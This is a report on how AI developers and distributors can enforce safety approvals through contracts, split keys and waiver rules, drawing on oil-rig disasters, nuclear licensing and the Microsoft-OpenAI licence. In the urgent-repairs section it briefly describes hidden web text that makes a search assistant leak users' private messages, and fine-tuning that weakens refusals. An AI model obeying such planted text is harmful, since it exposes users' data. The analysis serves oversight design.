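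People stopped doing the joint inspection because it was inconvenient, though no one had decided to waive it, and the paperwork still looked complete. Oil & Gas Journal (1990) reported that Piper Alpha also routinely kept its diesel fire pumps on manual control during diving work, despite a recommendation to change this. Manual control hindered the fire-fighting system, though scale would have blocked many of its water outlets anyway.

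Gas from the pipelines connecting Piper Alpha to other platforms fed the fire. The first explosions cut communications between the platforms, which delayed the shutdown on two of them, Claymore and Tartan, because their crews needed information from Piper Alpha. A rule requiring them to shut down whenever they lost contact would have removed that problem, although a broken radio could then stop production on several platforms at once. It is uncertain how many lives an earlier shutdown would have saved.

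### What changed, and whether it worked

Cullen made 106 recommendations, according to The Press and Journal. Britain later required offshore operators to write a safety case, which argues that an installation is safe, and submit it to the regulator for acceptance. After Macondo, the United States temporarily banned deepwater drilling and tightened its rules, and the National Commission called for a "fundamental transformation" of the industry's safety culture.

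The evidence on whether the American changes worked is discouraging. In April 2016 the Chemical Safety Board found that "a culture of minimal regulatory compliance" persisted in the Gulf, as ISHN (2016) reported. It argued that the new rules put too little responsibility on companies to reduce risk and gave the regulator too little power to oversee them. This judgement of the rules and the industry's attitude is ten years old, and a count of accidents before and after the changes would be stronger evidence.

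BP's partners did not run the test, but they paid heavily for it. Anadarko agreed to pay BP $4 billion (BP 2011), and MOEX paid $1.065 billion (Oil & Gas Journal, *BP, Mitsui reach $1 billion settlement for oil spill*). Neither settlement included an admission of liability. The operating agreement required BP to bear the losses alone if its gross negligence caused them, but Offshore Engineer's *BP drilling again* reports that Anadarko gave up its claim of gross negligence in the settlement.

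Better incentives between the partners might not have prevented the accident, because sharing losses fairly does not help much when the people in control believe they are safe. The distributor in the earlier AI example bears all the cost of a delay but only half the harm from a bad release. BP's incentives were more balanced, because it had agreed to bear 65% of both the well's costs and any ordinary losses. Its staff on the rig still misread the test, even though their own lives were at risk.

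### Where AI is different

A drilling crew has physical signs of danger, such as rising pressure or mud coming out of a well when the pumps are off. It also knows what usually goes wrong. A 2007 study by the US regulator had already named cementing problems as one of the most significant causes of blowouts. Nobody has a comparable list for new AI models, and the available measurements can be misleading. For example, test users liked the flattering version of GPT-4o when OpenAI tried it out.

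Oil companies also face more outside control than distributors do, though the difference is smaller than it looks. A regulator reviews oil companies' plans, and their technical standards took decades to develop, while a distributor may need no government permit for a trial on 1% of its users. But even at Macondo, which had both a regulator and many industry standards, the most important test had no official pass mark.

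AI partners can act on doubts more easily than oil partners can. A crew that doubts its cement may face days of repairs, but stopping the search trial causes so little disruption that weak evidence is enough to justify it, at least if the old model is still running.

### Changes to the search trial

The decision clause proposed earlier gives the developer the right to stop the trial on its own. Anadarko and MOEX had no such right over the well. To make that right useful, the partners should agree before the launch on what counts as failure. Suppose reviewers read 5,000 medical conversations from the trial each day, and the old model gives seriously wrong advice in one out of 1,000. If the new model is no worse, they would expect to find about five cases a day. The partners could agree to stop the trial if reviewers find 12 or more in one day.

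If the new model is no worse than the old one and the errors are independent, it would reach 12 errors on about 0.5% of days, so a two-week trial would have roughly a 7% chance of being stopped unnecessarily. If the new model makes three times as many errors, the rule has an 82% chance of stopping the trial on the first day and a 97% chance within two days. The partners might prefer a different threshold, but they should choose it before the distributor has an exciting result to defend.

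They also need a rule for conflicting measurements. At Macondo, the crew had two conflicting readings, accepted the reassuring one and left the other unexplained. If an automated filter shows no change while the reviewers find 14 dangerous answers, the trial should stop, and it should resume only after someone who doesn't work on the launch has explained those answers.

The developer should see these figures when the distributor does, with users' personal details removed. If the developer's data feed fails for more than 15 minutes, the system should automatically return users to the old model. This would cause some needless interruptions, but the developer would never have to rely on the distributor to report trouble during an outage.

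Handovers need similar care, because a trial runs day and night. An engineer might switch off a medical filter for repairs in the afternoon, and a colleague on the night shift might then expand the trial from 1% of users to 5%. A written note could go unread, as the permit on Piper Alpha did. It would be safer if the launch software blocked any expansion while a required filter was off.

Finally, the partners should list every service that uses the trial model's answers. If the distributor's email assistant copies medical advice from the search assistant, stopping only the search trial would leave the email assistant sending out that advice. One stop order should therefore cut off both, without waiting for the two product teams to contact each other.

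## Making a refusal hold: contracts, access and split keys

The decision clause for the search trial lets the developer refuse or stop a launch, but the distributor has its own copy of the model and its own servers, so the developer needs a way to enforce a refusal. A contract can make ignoring a refusal expensive, and a technical lock can make it difficult. Neither helps much if another part of the deal has already given the distributor everything it needs to go ahead.

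### Making approval part of the licence

The developer's strongest contract term makes approval a condition of the licence, so the distributor may run only versions both parties have approved. A weaker contract grants a general licence and puts the promise to seek approval in a separate clause. The two contracts may differ by only a few lines, but an American court can treat a breach very differently. A distributor that breaks the condition has no permission to use the model and may be infringing copyright, whereas one that breaks the separate promise keeps its licence and owes compensation.

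This distinction mattered in a dispute between Sun Microsystems and Microsoft. In 1996 Sun licensed its Java programming language to Microsoft, on terms that required Microsoft's versions to pass Sun's compatibility tests. Sun sued the next year, alleging that Microsoft was shipping incompatible versions. A judge ordered Microsoft to comply, but in 1999 an appeals court set the order aside because the judge had not decided whether the testing requirement limited the licence or was a separate promise. More than two years into the lawsuit, the judge ruled that it was a separate promise, though Sun still won an order on other grounds.

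Courts have not settled whether copyright protects model weights, since a training process rather than a person sets the numbers. The contract should therefore also treat the weights as a trade secret and state that any unapproved use is unauthorised.

Many contracts recognise a waiver or amendment only if every party has signed it. In 2018 the UK Supreme Court enforced such a rule against Rock Advertising, which had fallen behind on its office fees. The company claimed that the landlord's credit controller had orally agreed to a new payment schedule, but the court held that an unsigned change had no effect. The same rule would stop an executive at an AI partner from relying on a claim that somebody waived a test during a phone call.

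Partners also need a rule that tolerating one breach is not consent to the next. Without it, a distributor could argue that the developer's silence after an earlier trial, such as Microsoft's in India, had changed what the agreement required. Some courts will find that a long pattern of tolerance has waived even this rule, so the developer should object to every breach in writing, even if it takes no other action.

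A right to suspend lets the developer withhold models without first winning in court. The right should be narrow, so that the developer can suspend one model or withhold the next. Those threats are more believable than cutting off every model the distributor uses, which would damage both companies so much that the developer might never do it.

The developer also has to find out about the breach. An auditor who visits every 90 days would arrive, on average, 45 days after an unapproved trial began, when a two-week trial would be over. A daily record of which models the distributor served to the public would reveal the trial much sooner, but only if the record is complete. The auditor is more useful for checking that record against the servers than for discovering a trial without it.

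### Why compensation comes too late

Suppose the distributor gains $2 million by launching three weeks early, and the launch has a 5% chance of causing the developer $10 million of provable harm. The distributor would pay an average of $500,000 in compensation, leaving it with an average net gain of $1.5 million from breaking the agreement. If the developer finds out about the breach only half the time, the average compensation falls to $250,000.

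In practice, the developer could recover even less. Technology contracts often cap each party's liability and exclude indirect losses such as damage to reputation. The developer also can't normally recover for harm to the distributor's users, because it did not suffer that harm itself. Partners could agree in advance on a large payment for any unapproved launch, but courts may refuse to enforce a sum that looks like a punishment. A term requiring the distributor to give up whatever it earned from the launch is easier to defend, and it removes much of the reason to launch without approval.

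A court order is a better remedy because it can stop the launch. Before granting one, American judges consider whether the harm is irreparable, whether money would be enough, which side would suffer more and what serves the public. A contract can record that both companies consider the harm from an unapproved launch irreparable, which may persuade a judge but does not bind one.

The developer also has to get to a judge quickly. Many international contracts send disputes to private arbitration, and under the emergency rules of the International Chamber of Commerce, an arbitrator has up to 15 days after receiving the file to issue an order. The search trial would last only 14 days, so it could end before the order is issued. The contract should therefore let either party go straight to court.

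A developer could also use an order to hold back a rival. American courts usually require the party asking for an early order to put up money, which can compensate the other side if the order turns out to be wrong. A developer with a weak case therefore has to consider whether to risk that money.

### What lenders will not let a majority change

When several banks lend to the same company, their contract has to specify who can excuse the borrower from a requirement. These syndicated loans are a useful precedent because lenders treat the many small requests they face differently from the few dangerous ones.

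Suppose ten lenders each hold a tenth of a loan, and the borrower wants two extra weeks to deliver its accounts. Under standard London market terms, lenders holding two-thirds of the loan can agree to this, so seven of the ten are enough. American agreements usually require just over half. But if the borrower wants to pay less interest or repay the loan later, every affected lender has to agree. Lenders call these protected terms "sacred rights".

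AI partners could draw up a similar list. A consortium of five might let three members excuse a late report but require all five to agree before dropping a biological weapons test or removing a member's right to stop a release. Changes to the voting rule must be on the list too. Otherwise, three members could vote to lower the threshold for dropping the test and then drop it.

Loan agreements also deal with lenders that hold up decisions. Some ignore the votes of lenders that miss a deadline, and some let the borrower replace a lender that rejects a change most of the others accept. These rules would be a poor model for safety reviewers. A replaced lender loses nothing if the loan is repaid late, because somebody has bought its share, but replacing a reviewer who objected does not make users any safer.

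An exception in a contract can weaken even a sacred right. In 2020 Serta Simmons Bedding, an American mattress company, borrowed $200 million from a group of its existing lenders, who also exchanged their old loans for new ones that ranked ahead of the other lenders' loans. The original agreement required lenders to share repayments in proportion, and a majority of lenders could not change that requirement. But an exception allowed the company to buy back loans on the "open market", and Serta argued that the exchange qualified.

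A federal appeals court rejected that argument on 31 December 2024, more than four years after the deal. On the same day, a New York court upheld a similar exchange by the communications company Mitel, whose agreement had a more broadly worded exception. Nobody in either case had to waive the protected right, because the dispute was about what the right covered. The equivalent in AI would be a rule requiring unanimous approval for every release, with an exception for "testing".

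Lenders normally hand over money only after the borrower has met the agreed conditions, so until then they can enforce a refusal simply by keeping the money. AI partners may lack this advantage. A developer that sends its weights to the distributor before approving the launch can no longer enforce a refusal by withholding them.

### What the Microsoft-OpenAI licence gave away

When Microsoft announced its first investment in OpenAI in July 2019, OpenAI seemed to have kept plenty of control. Greg Brockman told Fortune (2019) that OpenAI had "the option but not the obligation to license any given technology", and that it would not license something if doing so would conflict with its mission.

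The contract had already weakened another safety promise. OpenAI's charter included a "merge and assist" commitment to stop competing with another company that came closer to building AGI safely and to help it instead. Dario Amodei, then a senior researcher at OpenAI, made preserving this commitment his first safety demand in the Microsoft negotiations, and Altman agreed. As the deal was closing, Amodei found a provision that let Microsoft block any merger, according to the *New Yorker* investigation that thezvi quotes. Amodei recalled that Altman denied the provision existed even as Amodei pointed to it. Altman says he doesn't remember this.

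Tech Brew likewise describes the provision as a veto over the merge-and-assist commitment. The contract let another company block part of OpenAI's charter without any change to the charter itself. Partners can guard against this with a clause stating that the safety terms override everything else they have signed. Someone responsible for safety should also read the final version, since Amodei discovered the problem only when he read it.

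OpenAI had few ways to take back its technology after licensing it to Microsoft. Holmes, Palazzolo and Efrati write in *OpenAI and Microsoft Duel Over AGI in High-Stakes Negotiation* that Microsoft had access through 2030, and that the only risk to that access was a decision by OpenAI's board that the company's AI could outsmart humans. If so, the board could not have cut off access merely because a less capable model had failed a safety test.

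The threshold also had little to do with danger. Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, cites reports that a 2023 agreement defined AGI as systems able to generate the maximum profits promised to early investors, about $100 billion. A model that could design a weapon but made little money would not have met that definition.

Microsoft (2025) wrote that its rights under the October 2025 agreement would include models developed after AGI, "with appropriate safety guardrails". Its announcement doesn't define the guardrails or name anyone to judge whether they are appropriate, so the two companies could disagree about that indefinitely. The announcement is more specific about what happens if Microsoft uses OpenAI's technology to build its own AGI before OpenAI declares that it has built AGI. Limits then apply to computing power, which an auditor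 can measure, though they are much larger than the systems used to train the leading models of the time.

Microsoft kept its rights to the model weights and to the code for running and fine-tuning models. If it had copies of both, it could operate and adjust a model without further help from OpenAI. A cloud company has good reason to want these rights, since its customers would suffer if OpenAI suddenly stopped supplying models. But they also leave OpenAI with little to withhold in a dispute over a launch.

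When OpenAI announced the amended terms of April 2026, it did not mention safety guardrails or approval before a release. The announcement is a summary, so the contract may still contain such conditions. If it doesn't, Microsoft would keep its licence even if a safety promise were broken. Now that OpenAI can sell through other cloud companies, it will also need equally firm terms with each of them, because otherwise one company could launch a model that another has to hold back.

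### The Pentagon's use of OpenAI models through Azure

A broad licence can also let a distributor set the rules for its own customers. In 2023 OpenAI's usage policy banned "military and warfare" uses, yet The Intercept (2024) reports that Microsoft began selling GPT-4 to defence customers in June 2023. Microsoft also proposed that year that the US Defense Department use DALL-E, OpenAI's image generator, to help build software for military operations, according to slides that The Intercept reviewed.

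Wired later reported, citing unnamed sources, that the Pentagon had experimented with OpenAI's models that year through Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. Gizmodo's *Pentagon Reportedly Used Microsoft Workaround to Test OpenAI Models, Despite Ban* summarises the report. Microsoft confirmed that the Azure OpenAI Service became available to the US government in 2023, but did not say exactly when the Pentagon gained access. OpenAI removed the blanket ban in January 2024.

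Microsoft said the service was "subject to Microsoft terms of service". If its licence let it set those terms, it may have broken no agreement. OpenAI's ban would then have applied only to customers who came to OpenAI directly, and those customers could still have got the models from Microsoft. The Hans India's *Pentagon May Have Accessed OpenAI Models via Microsoft Azure* reports that people inside OpenAI were unsure whether the ban covered Azure. Employees saw Pentagon officials visiting the company's San Francisco offices and wondered how far the cooperation went.

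This restricted customers, and nobody has reported that it involved the joint safety board. But a release approval can fail in the same way. If a developer approves a model to answer search questions, and the distributor sells it to a hospital to recommend drug doses, the developer's tests may have little bearing on the actual risk.

The usual remedy is a flow-down clause, which requires the distributor to put the developer's restrictions into its own customer contracts. It works only if the developer is prepared to lose customers who reject the restrictions, as Anthropic did in its 2026 dispute with the Pentagon. The distributor may reasonably object that it can't run a stable business if the developer can change its customers' terms without notice. A notice period for new restrictions, with an exception for newly discovered dangers, would meet that objection.

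### Customers who need fewer filters

An approval may depend as much on the filters around a model as on the model itself. Microsoft lets Azure customers apply to modify its filters, which it now calls guardrails, or its abuse monitoring. An earlier version of the rules, *Limited access to Azure OpenAI Service*, allowed these changes only for customers and partners who worked with a Microsoft account team, and further limited how they could use the service.

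Some customers have good reasons to need exceptions. A company that moderates violent posts needs a model that will read them. Microsoft's ordinary abuse monitoring can involve storing prompts and having people read them, but a law firm may have no right to let Microsoft's staff see its clients' documents. Microsoft says it created the option to modify this monitoring for customers with this kind of confidential data.

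Each exception still changes what the partners approved. Suppose a model gives 200 dangerous answers per million requests and a filter blocks 95% of them, so users see 10. If customers with 2% of the traffic turn the filter off and ask the same kinds of questions as everyone else, users will see 13.8 per million (9.8 with the filter and 4 without), 38% more than the partners expected. If those customers have also reduced the monitoring, the distributor may not notice.

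Under the published Azure rules, Microsoft decides on these requests. A shared check should either include exceptions in the original approval, with a limit on how much traffic they can cover, or require the developer to approve each one. The first option is more practical for a service with thousands of business customers.

### What European law assigns to each company

A company has some duties under EU law that no contract can remove. The AI Act requires the "provider" of a general-purpose model to document it and give information to companies that build on it. If the model poses "systemic risk", which the law presumes of any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, the provider must also evaluate it, reduce its risks and report serious incidents. The European Commission can require a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. A provider can pay its distributor to do some of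 this work, but the provider remains responsible to the regulator.

A company that modifies a model can also become a model provider, with duties that cover only its modification. The Commission's 2025 guidelines set the usual threshold at one-third of the computation used to train the original. If the developer used 6 × 10²⁵ operations, a distributor would need more than 2 × 10²⁵ to cross it, far more than ordinary fine-tuning uses. Most distributors that change a model's behaviour will therefore not take on these duties, so partners still need a contract that says which changes require approval.

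The Act has a separate rule for "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring. A company that substantially modifies one, or changes the purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk, takes over as its provider. A company that puts its own name on a high-risk system also becomes the provider, but in that case a contract can allocate the duties differently.

The Act exempts research, testing and development before a product reaches the market, but not testing in real-world conditions. A distributor running the search trial in Europe therefore could not claim the exemption by calling 400,000 members of the public test subjects. The Act gives regulators power over the companies, but it does not give the developer a vote on its partner's launch.

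### Keeping the model out of the operator's hands

A developer that doesn't want to depend on courts can limit what the distributor holds. The simplest way is hosted access, in which the developer keeps the weights and can enforce a refusal by cutting off the distributor's access.

But this makes the distributor dependent on the developer for every response. A fault at the developer, or a commercial dispute, could shut down the search assistant for 40 million people. The developer may not have full control, because many developers rent their servers from the distributor. Microsoft, for instance, remains OpenAI's primary cloud partner. Serving a model from a partner's data centre therefore protects it much less than running it on independent hardware.

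Time-limited access is a compromise in which the distributor runs the model, but its servers need fresh permission from the developer every day or week. If permission lasts seven days, a refusal to renew takes effect three and a half days later on average. If permission lasts an hour, a refusal takes effect sooner, but a two-hour fault in the renewal system would interrupt the service.

Saparning (2026), in *AI Deployment Authorisation*, proposes a more elaborate version in which an AI system needs a digitally signed certificate to operate. The certificate would state what the system may do and when the permission expires. It would also contain a digital fingerprint of the evidence behind the decision, so that nobody could later alter the test results undetected. The issuer could revoke the certificate after an incident. Saparning intends the design for regulators and insurers, but two partners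 could also use it.

The proposal is untested, and one of its formulas shows a danger of automating permission. The formula approves a system only if each of its five scores, which include risk and the quality of human control, reaches a threshold. But Saparning defines the risk score as the probability and severity of harm, so unless the scale is reversed, a more dangerous system would pass more easily. Software would apply the rule as written, though a human reviewer would probably notice the problem.

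| Arrangement | How the developer enforces a refusal | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Distributor holds a full copy | Goes to court or withholds later models | The launch can continue in the meantime |
| Developer serves the model | Stops answering requests | The distributor depends on the developer for everything |
| Permission expires | Declines to renew it | The model runs until the permission ends |
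| Two parties must sign | Withholds its signature | The operator may control the software that checks signatures |
| Each party holds part of the model | Withholds its part | Slow, and the other party may be able to replace the missing part |

### Two keys for one missile

Britain and the United States shared control of nuclear missiles in a similar way. Between 1958 and 1963, the Royal Air Force operated up to 60 American-made Thor missiles from bases in eastern England. Britain owned the missiles, but the United States kept ownership and custody of the warheads. The two governments agreed in 1958 that launching the missiles would be "a matter for joint decision". At each site, a British officer had the key that started the launch and an American officer had the key that armed the warhead.

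The keys were an effective check because each country had something the other needed. Britain had the missiles, the crews and the land, while the Americans had the warheads. If the RAF had owned the warheads too and only promised to wait for an American signature, the second key would have been much weaker protection. Protection is similarly weak when a distributor runs a complete copy of a model on its own servers. The distributor can ignore a signature rule because it already has everything the signature is supposed to release.

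To get closer to the Thor arrangement, the developer can send the weights encrypted and split the key. The cryptographer Adi Shamir published a way to do this in 1979. If the secret is 7, it can be hidden in a straight line that crosses the vertical axis at 7, such as y = 7 + 3x. Each party gets one point on the line. The distributor gets (1, 10), the developer gets (2, 13) and a neutral chair gets (3, 16). Any two points determine the line, and therefore the secret, but many lines pass through a single point. Real systems use very large numbers and arithmetic that wraps around like a clock, so a single point reveals nothing about the secret.

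The key can be split to match the consent rule. Two shares with both required means joint approval, while three shares with any two required means a majority. However, the scheme works the same way whatever a refusal is about, and the chair may overrule a refusal about translation quality but not one about biological weapons. The chair therefore has to know which refusals are binding and withhold the third share in those cases.

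Once two parties combine their shares, somebody has the whole key and could keep it. Special hardware reduces this problem. Nvidia's H100 chip, for example, has a protected mode that hides a model's weights from the server's operators and gives outsiders signed proof of which software is running. The developer could supply its share only to servers that prove they are running the agreed software. This still relies on the chip maker and on hardware in the distributor's building.

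### Splitting the model itself

In *Scaling Shared Model Governance via Model Splitting* (2018), Martic and colleagues at DeepMind proposed dividing the model instead of a key. Each party would hold some of a neural network's parameters, so running the whole network would require everyone's cooperation. The scheme fails if one party can easily rebuild the part it lacks, so they measured how hard that is.

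Researchers removed parts of trained image-recognition networks and video-game-playing agents, retrained the missing parts, and compared the effort with that of training the originals. Replacing the missing part was harder for the game-playing agents, because the retrained part could not learn from examples of the original agent's play. The type and position of the missing parameters mattered more than their number, so keeping half of a model does not necessarily give a developer half of the control.

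The results support splitting only in some settings where training is very expensive, as the researchers concluded. Today's language models cost far more to train than the networks they tested, which favours splitting. But text for retraining is plentiful, and a capable distributor may have similar models of its own. Tests on small networks from 2018 can't show whether the higher training cost outweighs these drawbacks.

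Later work has shown that divided models can run, though the purpose was usually different. Petals, a system published in 2022 to share the cost of hardware, ran a language model with 176 billion parameters across volunteers' computers and produced about one word fragment per second. Researchers have also used secure multi-party computation, in which several computers work on encrypted pieces of the data without revealing them to each other. Using this method, a 2023 system called PUMA took about five minutes to produce one word fragment with a much smaller model. At that rate, an answer of 200 fragments would take nearly 17 hours.

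A plain split between two data centres would be much faster. If each word fragment requires a 20-millisecond round trip between the companies, a 200-fragment answer takes four extra seconds. Users of a search assistant would notice the delay but could tolerate it during a trial. The distributor would depend on the developer as much as with remote service, so splitting is mainly attractive when neither company will let the other hold the whole model.

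### When a lock gets in the way

Thor crews needed about 15 minutes to launch, mostly because they had to fuel the missile first, but Britain expected about four minutes' warning of a Soviet missile attack. Any consultation between the two governments would have added to the launch time. People who expect to need a weapon quickly have a reason to weaken its locks. Bruce Blair, a former American missile officer, claimed that commanders set the launch codes for Minuteman missiles to a row of zeros for years to avoid delays, which the US Air Force has denied.

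A lock that delays a product launch by a day usually does little harm, but a repair may be urgent. Suppose a repair needs one signature from each of two companies, and each company's only authorised signer is reachable 80% of the time on a Sunday night. The chance of reaching both is 64%. If each company authorises three people who are independently reachable 80% of the time, the chance of reaching a signer at both companies rises to about 98%. A serious fault could still occur when at least one company has no signer available, and the people who are reachable may disagree.

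Partners should therefore require two keys only for steps that increase risk, such as launching a model, adding users or removing a filter. Withdrawing a model or restoring a filter should require one. A new repair is harder to classify, because a change meant to fix one fault may cause another. During the trial, the distributor can return to the old model and prepare the repair without rushing.

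### An enforcement clause for the search trial

These paragraphs continue the decision clause, which ended at paragraph 7.

8. The distributor's licence covers public use of a model only in the version, country and number of users approved under paragraphs 1 and 2, and only with the safeguards that the approval names. Any other public use is outside the licence.
9. A waiver takes effect only when a named officer of each company has signed it, and it applies to one release. Tolerating a breach is not consent to another.
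10. This clause overrides every other agreement between the parties, including launch deadlines. The distributor must put the same limits in its customers' contracts. It may reduce a filter or monitoring for a customer only within limits that the developer has approved.
11. The developer supplies each new model in encrypted form. Unlocking it requires two of three key shares, held by the distributor, the developer and the chair. The chair may use the third share only to carry out a decision that this clause allows.
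12. Permission to run a new model lasts 24 hours and renews automatically unless a party has stopped the release. The last approved model needs no renewal.
13. The distributor must send the developer a daily record of every model it served to the public and the number of users. An independent auditor may inspect the servers with 24 hours' notice.
14. If the distributor uses a model outside its licence, the developer may suspend that model and withhold later ones until the auditor confirms that the use has ended. The distributor must hand over all revenue from the use. Either party may ask a court for an urgent order without going to arbitration first.

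Suppose the distributor's vice-president again writes a memo waiving the developer's approval because a competitor is about to launch. The memo has only one company's signature, so it has no effect under paragraph 9. The servers can't unlock the model without a second share of the key, and if the distributor launched some other way, it would forfeit the revenue that made launching tempting.

The clause would also have settled the question that confused OpenAI's staff in 2023. If the distributor sold the trial model to a defence ministry, the sale would fall outside the licence unless the approval covered it, even if the distributor's own terms of service allowed it.

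The automatic renewal in paragraph 12 favours the distributor, because the trial continues if the developer does nothing. This is deliberate, since both companies have already approved the trial by then and a missed email shouldn't end it. If the old model also proves dangerous, the developer can stop it under paragraph 3, and users would get ordinary search results without an assistant.

A distributor determined to break the agreement might still find a way to launch without approval, because its engineers control the building, the servers and most of the software. But they would have to dismantle a lock that both companies had agreed to, and the distributor would then struggle to argue in court that it had misread the word "release". If the developer fears that this would not deter its partner, it should keep the weights and serve the trial itself.

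## When a waiver is justified and what its record must show

Under the enforcement clause, a waiver takes effect only when an officer of each company has signed it. The officers have to decide when to sign. A test that made sense when the partners wrote their agreement may be pointless for a particular model, and if the officers refuse every waiver, a company that has to wait two weeks for such a test will be tempted to skip it without telling the other partner.

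The usual grounds for a waiver are an emergency, an urgent repair, or a test that no longer fits the model. Each is sometimes sound, but an operator can apply any of them too broadly.

### Emergencies

American nuclear plants run under licences that set detailed conditions and operating limits. In 1982 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) proposed letting plants depart from these in an emergency. The resulting rule, 50.54(x), still appears in the June 2026 text of eCFR, the US government's online edition of federal regulations. It lets a plant take reasonable action outside its licence if the action is immediately needed to protect the public and no adequate action within the licence is immediately apparent.

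A senior operator, who holds a personal licence from the NRC, must approve the action before anyone takes it. This is the lowest rank that may give approval, according to the NRC's *When Licensees Depart From a License Condition or Technical Specification*. The approver is usually on shift, so nobody has to wait for head office. The plant must then notify the NRC immediately, and within an hour at most under section 50.72, so the NRC learns of the departure while it can still object or help. The NRC's newer Part 53 rules for reactors contain a similar exception, according to eCFR.

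A separate exception covers national security emergencies, which only an act of Congress or an order from the president can establish. This makes sense, because a senior operator can see that a pump has failed but is badly placed to judge whether the country's defence needs more electricity. The plant's owner might also profit from deciding that it does.

The distributor's search trial would almost never qualify for an exception like 50.54(x). The distributor can always return users to the old model or switch the assistant off, so it has an adequate response that the agreement allows. The partners therefore don't need to give it an emergency right to launch.

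A harder case is a release that protects people. Suppose criminals are breaking into one hospital a day through a software flaw that defenders have not found. A distributor wants to give 200 hospital security teams a new model that finds such flaws today, but the developer's review will take 14 days. Waiting would mean 14 more break-ins, and the distributor expects early access to prevent half of them. It also estimates a 2% chance that criminals get hold of the model and cause 200 extra break-ins. Releasing early would then prevent an expected seven break-ins and cause an expected four, so releasing is better. The two options are equal if the chance is 3.5%, and at 5% the release would cause an expected ten break-ins, so waiting is better.

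The decision depends on a number that the skipped review was supposed to estimate, and the distributor has a strong incentive to believe the lower figure. The partners could still waive part of the review. For example, the developer could spend one day testing whether someone could use a stolen account to build an attack, and the distributor could then start with 20 teams while the rest of the review continues.

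### Urgent repairs

Suppose the live search assistant reveals users' private messages whenever it reads a web page containing certain hidden text. The distributor has a repaired model and wants to launch it without the medical tests. The leak is urgent, but switching off the assistant would stop it just as quickly, so the waiver would mainly protect the distributor's traffic.

The repair may also cause new problems. Qi and colleagues showed in 2023 that fine-tuning a language model on harmless examples can weaken its refusals of dangerous requests. A new filter on an unchanged model is easier to assess, but it might block someone's question about an overdose.

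A waiver is easier to justify when switching the model off would itself hurt people. If a hospital relies on a model to detect intruders and has no replacement, the partners might run the 30 agreed tests that finish within an hour, deploy the repaired model, and run the other ten over the following week. The model should come out of service if it fails any of those ten.

### Tests that no longer fit

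Some tests are plainly irrelevant, such as a test of spoken answers for a model that produces only text. The decision is harder when a test has become too easy for the model. Suppose the agreement requires extra safeguards for any model that scores above 60% on a set of biology questions, and the new model scores 97%. The operator argues that the answers are in ordinary textbooks, so a high score no longer indicates danger, and asks to waive both the test and the safeguards.

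The operator may be right that the test's questions can't distinguish a dangerous model from a harmless one. If so, the partners have no evidence that this model is harmless, and they should keep the safeguards until a harder test provides some.

If partners keep waiving the same test, for example for three models in a row, they should either amend the agreement or find out why models can't pass it. Otherwise they may get used to the risk, as NASA's managers got used to foam striking the space shuttle.

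### Changes too small to need approval

Many waiver requests would be unnecessary if the agreement let the operator make minor changes on its own, but someone has to decide which changes are minor. Another nuclear rule, 50.59, leaves that decision to the plant but sets the criteria. The July 2026 text, in eCFR's *Changes, tests, and experiments*, lists eight effects, and a change that would have any of them needs the NRC's approval first. Four concern "more than a minimal increase" in the likelihood or consequences of accidents and equipment failures that the plant has already analysed. Two concern new types of accident or new results of a failure. The seventh covers changes to the design limits on barriers that contain radioactive material.

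The eighth covers changes to the evaluation method. A plant can't switch to a more forgiving calculation and then report that the risk is still low, unless the NRC has approved the new method for that use. In an AI partnership, the same rule would stop the operator from replacing the test questions, or the software that grades the answers, just before a difficult launch.

When a nuclear plant decides that a change doesn't need the NRC's approval, it must write down why. It reports these changes to the NRC at least every 24 months and keeps records of changes to the facility until its licence ends. The plant benefits from deciding that it doesn't need approval, but it has to apply fixed criteria, and an inspector can read its reasoning.

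That did not prevent a serious failure at San Onofre in California. Between 2009 and 2011, Southern California Edison replaced the plant's steam generators with new ones that each had 377 more tubes, among other design changes. It used 50.59 to justify most of those changes without prior approval. A tube leaked in January 2012, inspectors found unexpected wear on thousands of others, and Edison closed the plant permanently in 2013. The NRC's inspector general later found that the agency had missed opportunities to question Edison's evaluation. A written justification helps only if someone reviews it critically, preferably before the equipment is running.

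Small changes can also add up. Section 50.59 treats the plant's safety report as already including earlier changes, so each new change is measured against a baseline that may have moved. The effect could be large for a model that its owner adjusts daily. If each adjustment increases dangerous answers by 2%, thirty adjustments increase them by 81%. AI partners should compare every change with the last version they both approved.

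The NRC has proposed adding numerical limits to the rule. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards' *Proposed Rulemaking on Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices* (2026) explains that each change would have to add less than 5 in 10 million to the yearly probability of core damage, and the plant's total would have to stay below 1 in 10,000. A plant at half the total limit could make about 100 changes of nearly the maximum size before reaching it. Power Magazine's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* reports that this route would be optional. Plants could also change some methods of analysis without prior approval if the NRC had approved their process for validating them.

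The committee supported the proposal overall but warned that more flexibility came with "pitfalls to be avoided." The change still appeared to be pending in late October, when *Rule to Streamline Licensing for Reactor Designs OK'd* (gHale, 2026) described a different rule as the first major one completed under the same presidential order.

The committee also noted that the industry avoided such numbers in early uses of 50.59 because it had too little experience with risk assessment. AI partners are at that stage now. They can count wrong answers on a fixed test, but they could only guess whether an update adds one in two million to the yearly chance of a catastrophe.

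### Matching the approver to the risk

Some waivers amount to accepting a known danger, and a junior manager should not be able to accept a grave one. The US military's safety standard, MIL-STD-882E, addresses this by having staff rate each hazard's severity, from negligible to catastrophic, and its probability, from improbable to frequent. A table then converts the two ratings into a level of risk. The standard leaves the choice of approvers to separate Pentagon instructions, and slides published by NDIA (2015), a defence industry association, quote the one then in force. GlobalSpec's *Standard Practice System Safety* (2023) lists the standard's September 2023 revision as current.

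| Level of risk | Who could accept it in 2015 | Must the users' representative agree? |
|---|---|---|
| High | The service's top acquisition executive | Yes |
| Serious | The executive in charge of a group of programmes | Yes |
| Medium or low | The manager of the programme | No |

The users' representative speaks for the people who will operate the equipment or be near it. The standard, as quoted in AcqNotes' *element 7 accept risk and document*, requires the representative's "formal concurrence" before anyone accepts a high or serious risk. If later accidents or complaints show that a risk differs from the original estimate, somebody has to accept it again. According to NDIA, Pentagon policy since 2007 has also required acceptance before anyone is exposed to the hazard.

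Whoever assigns the grades can undermine the system. A critical hazard with an "occasional" probability is a serious risk, but the same hazard with a "remote" probability is only a medium one. Lowering the probability estimate by one step therefore moves the decision from a senior executive to the programme manager and removes the users' representative from it. A manager under pressure might do this without feeling dishonest, since few people can say exactly where "occasional" ends and "remote" begins.

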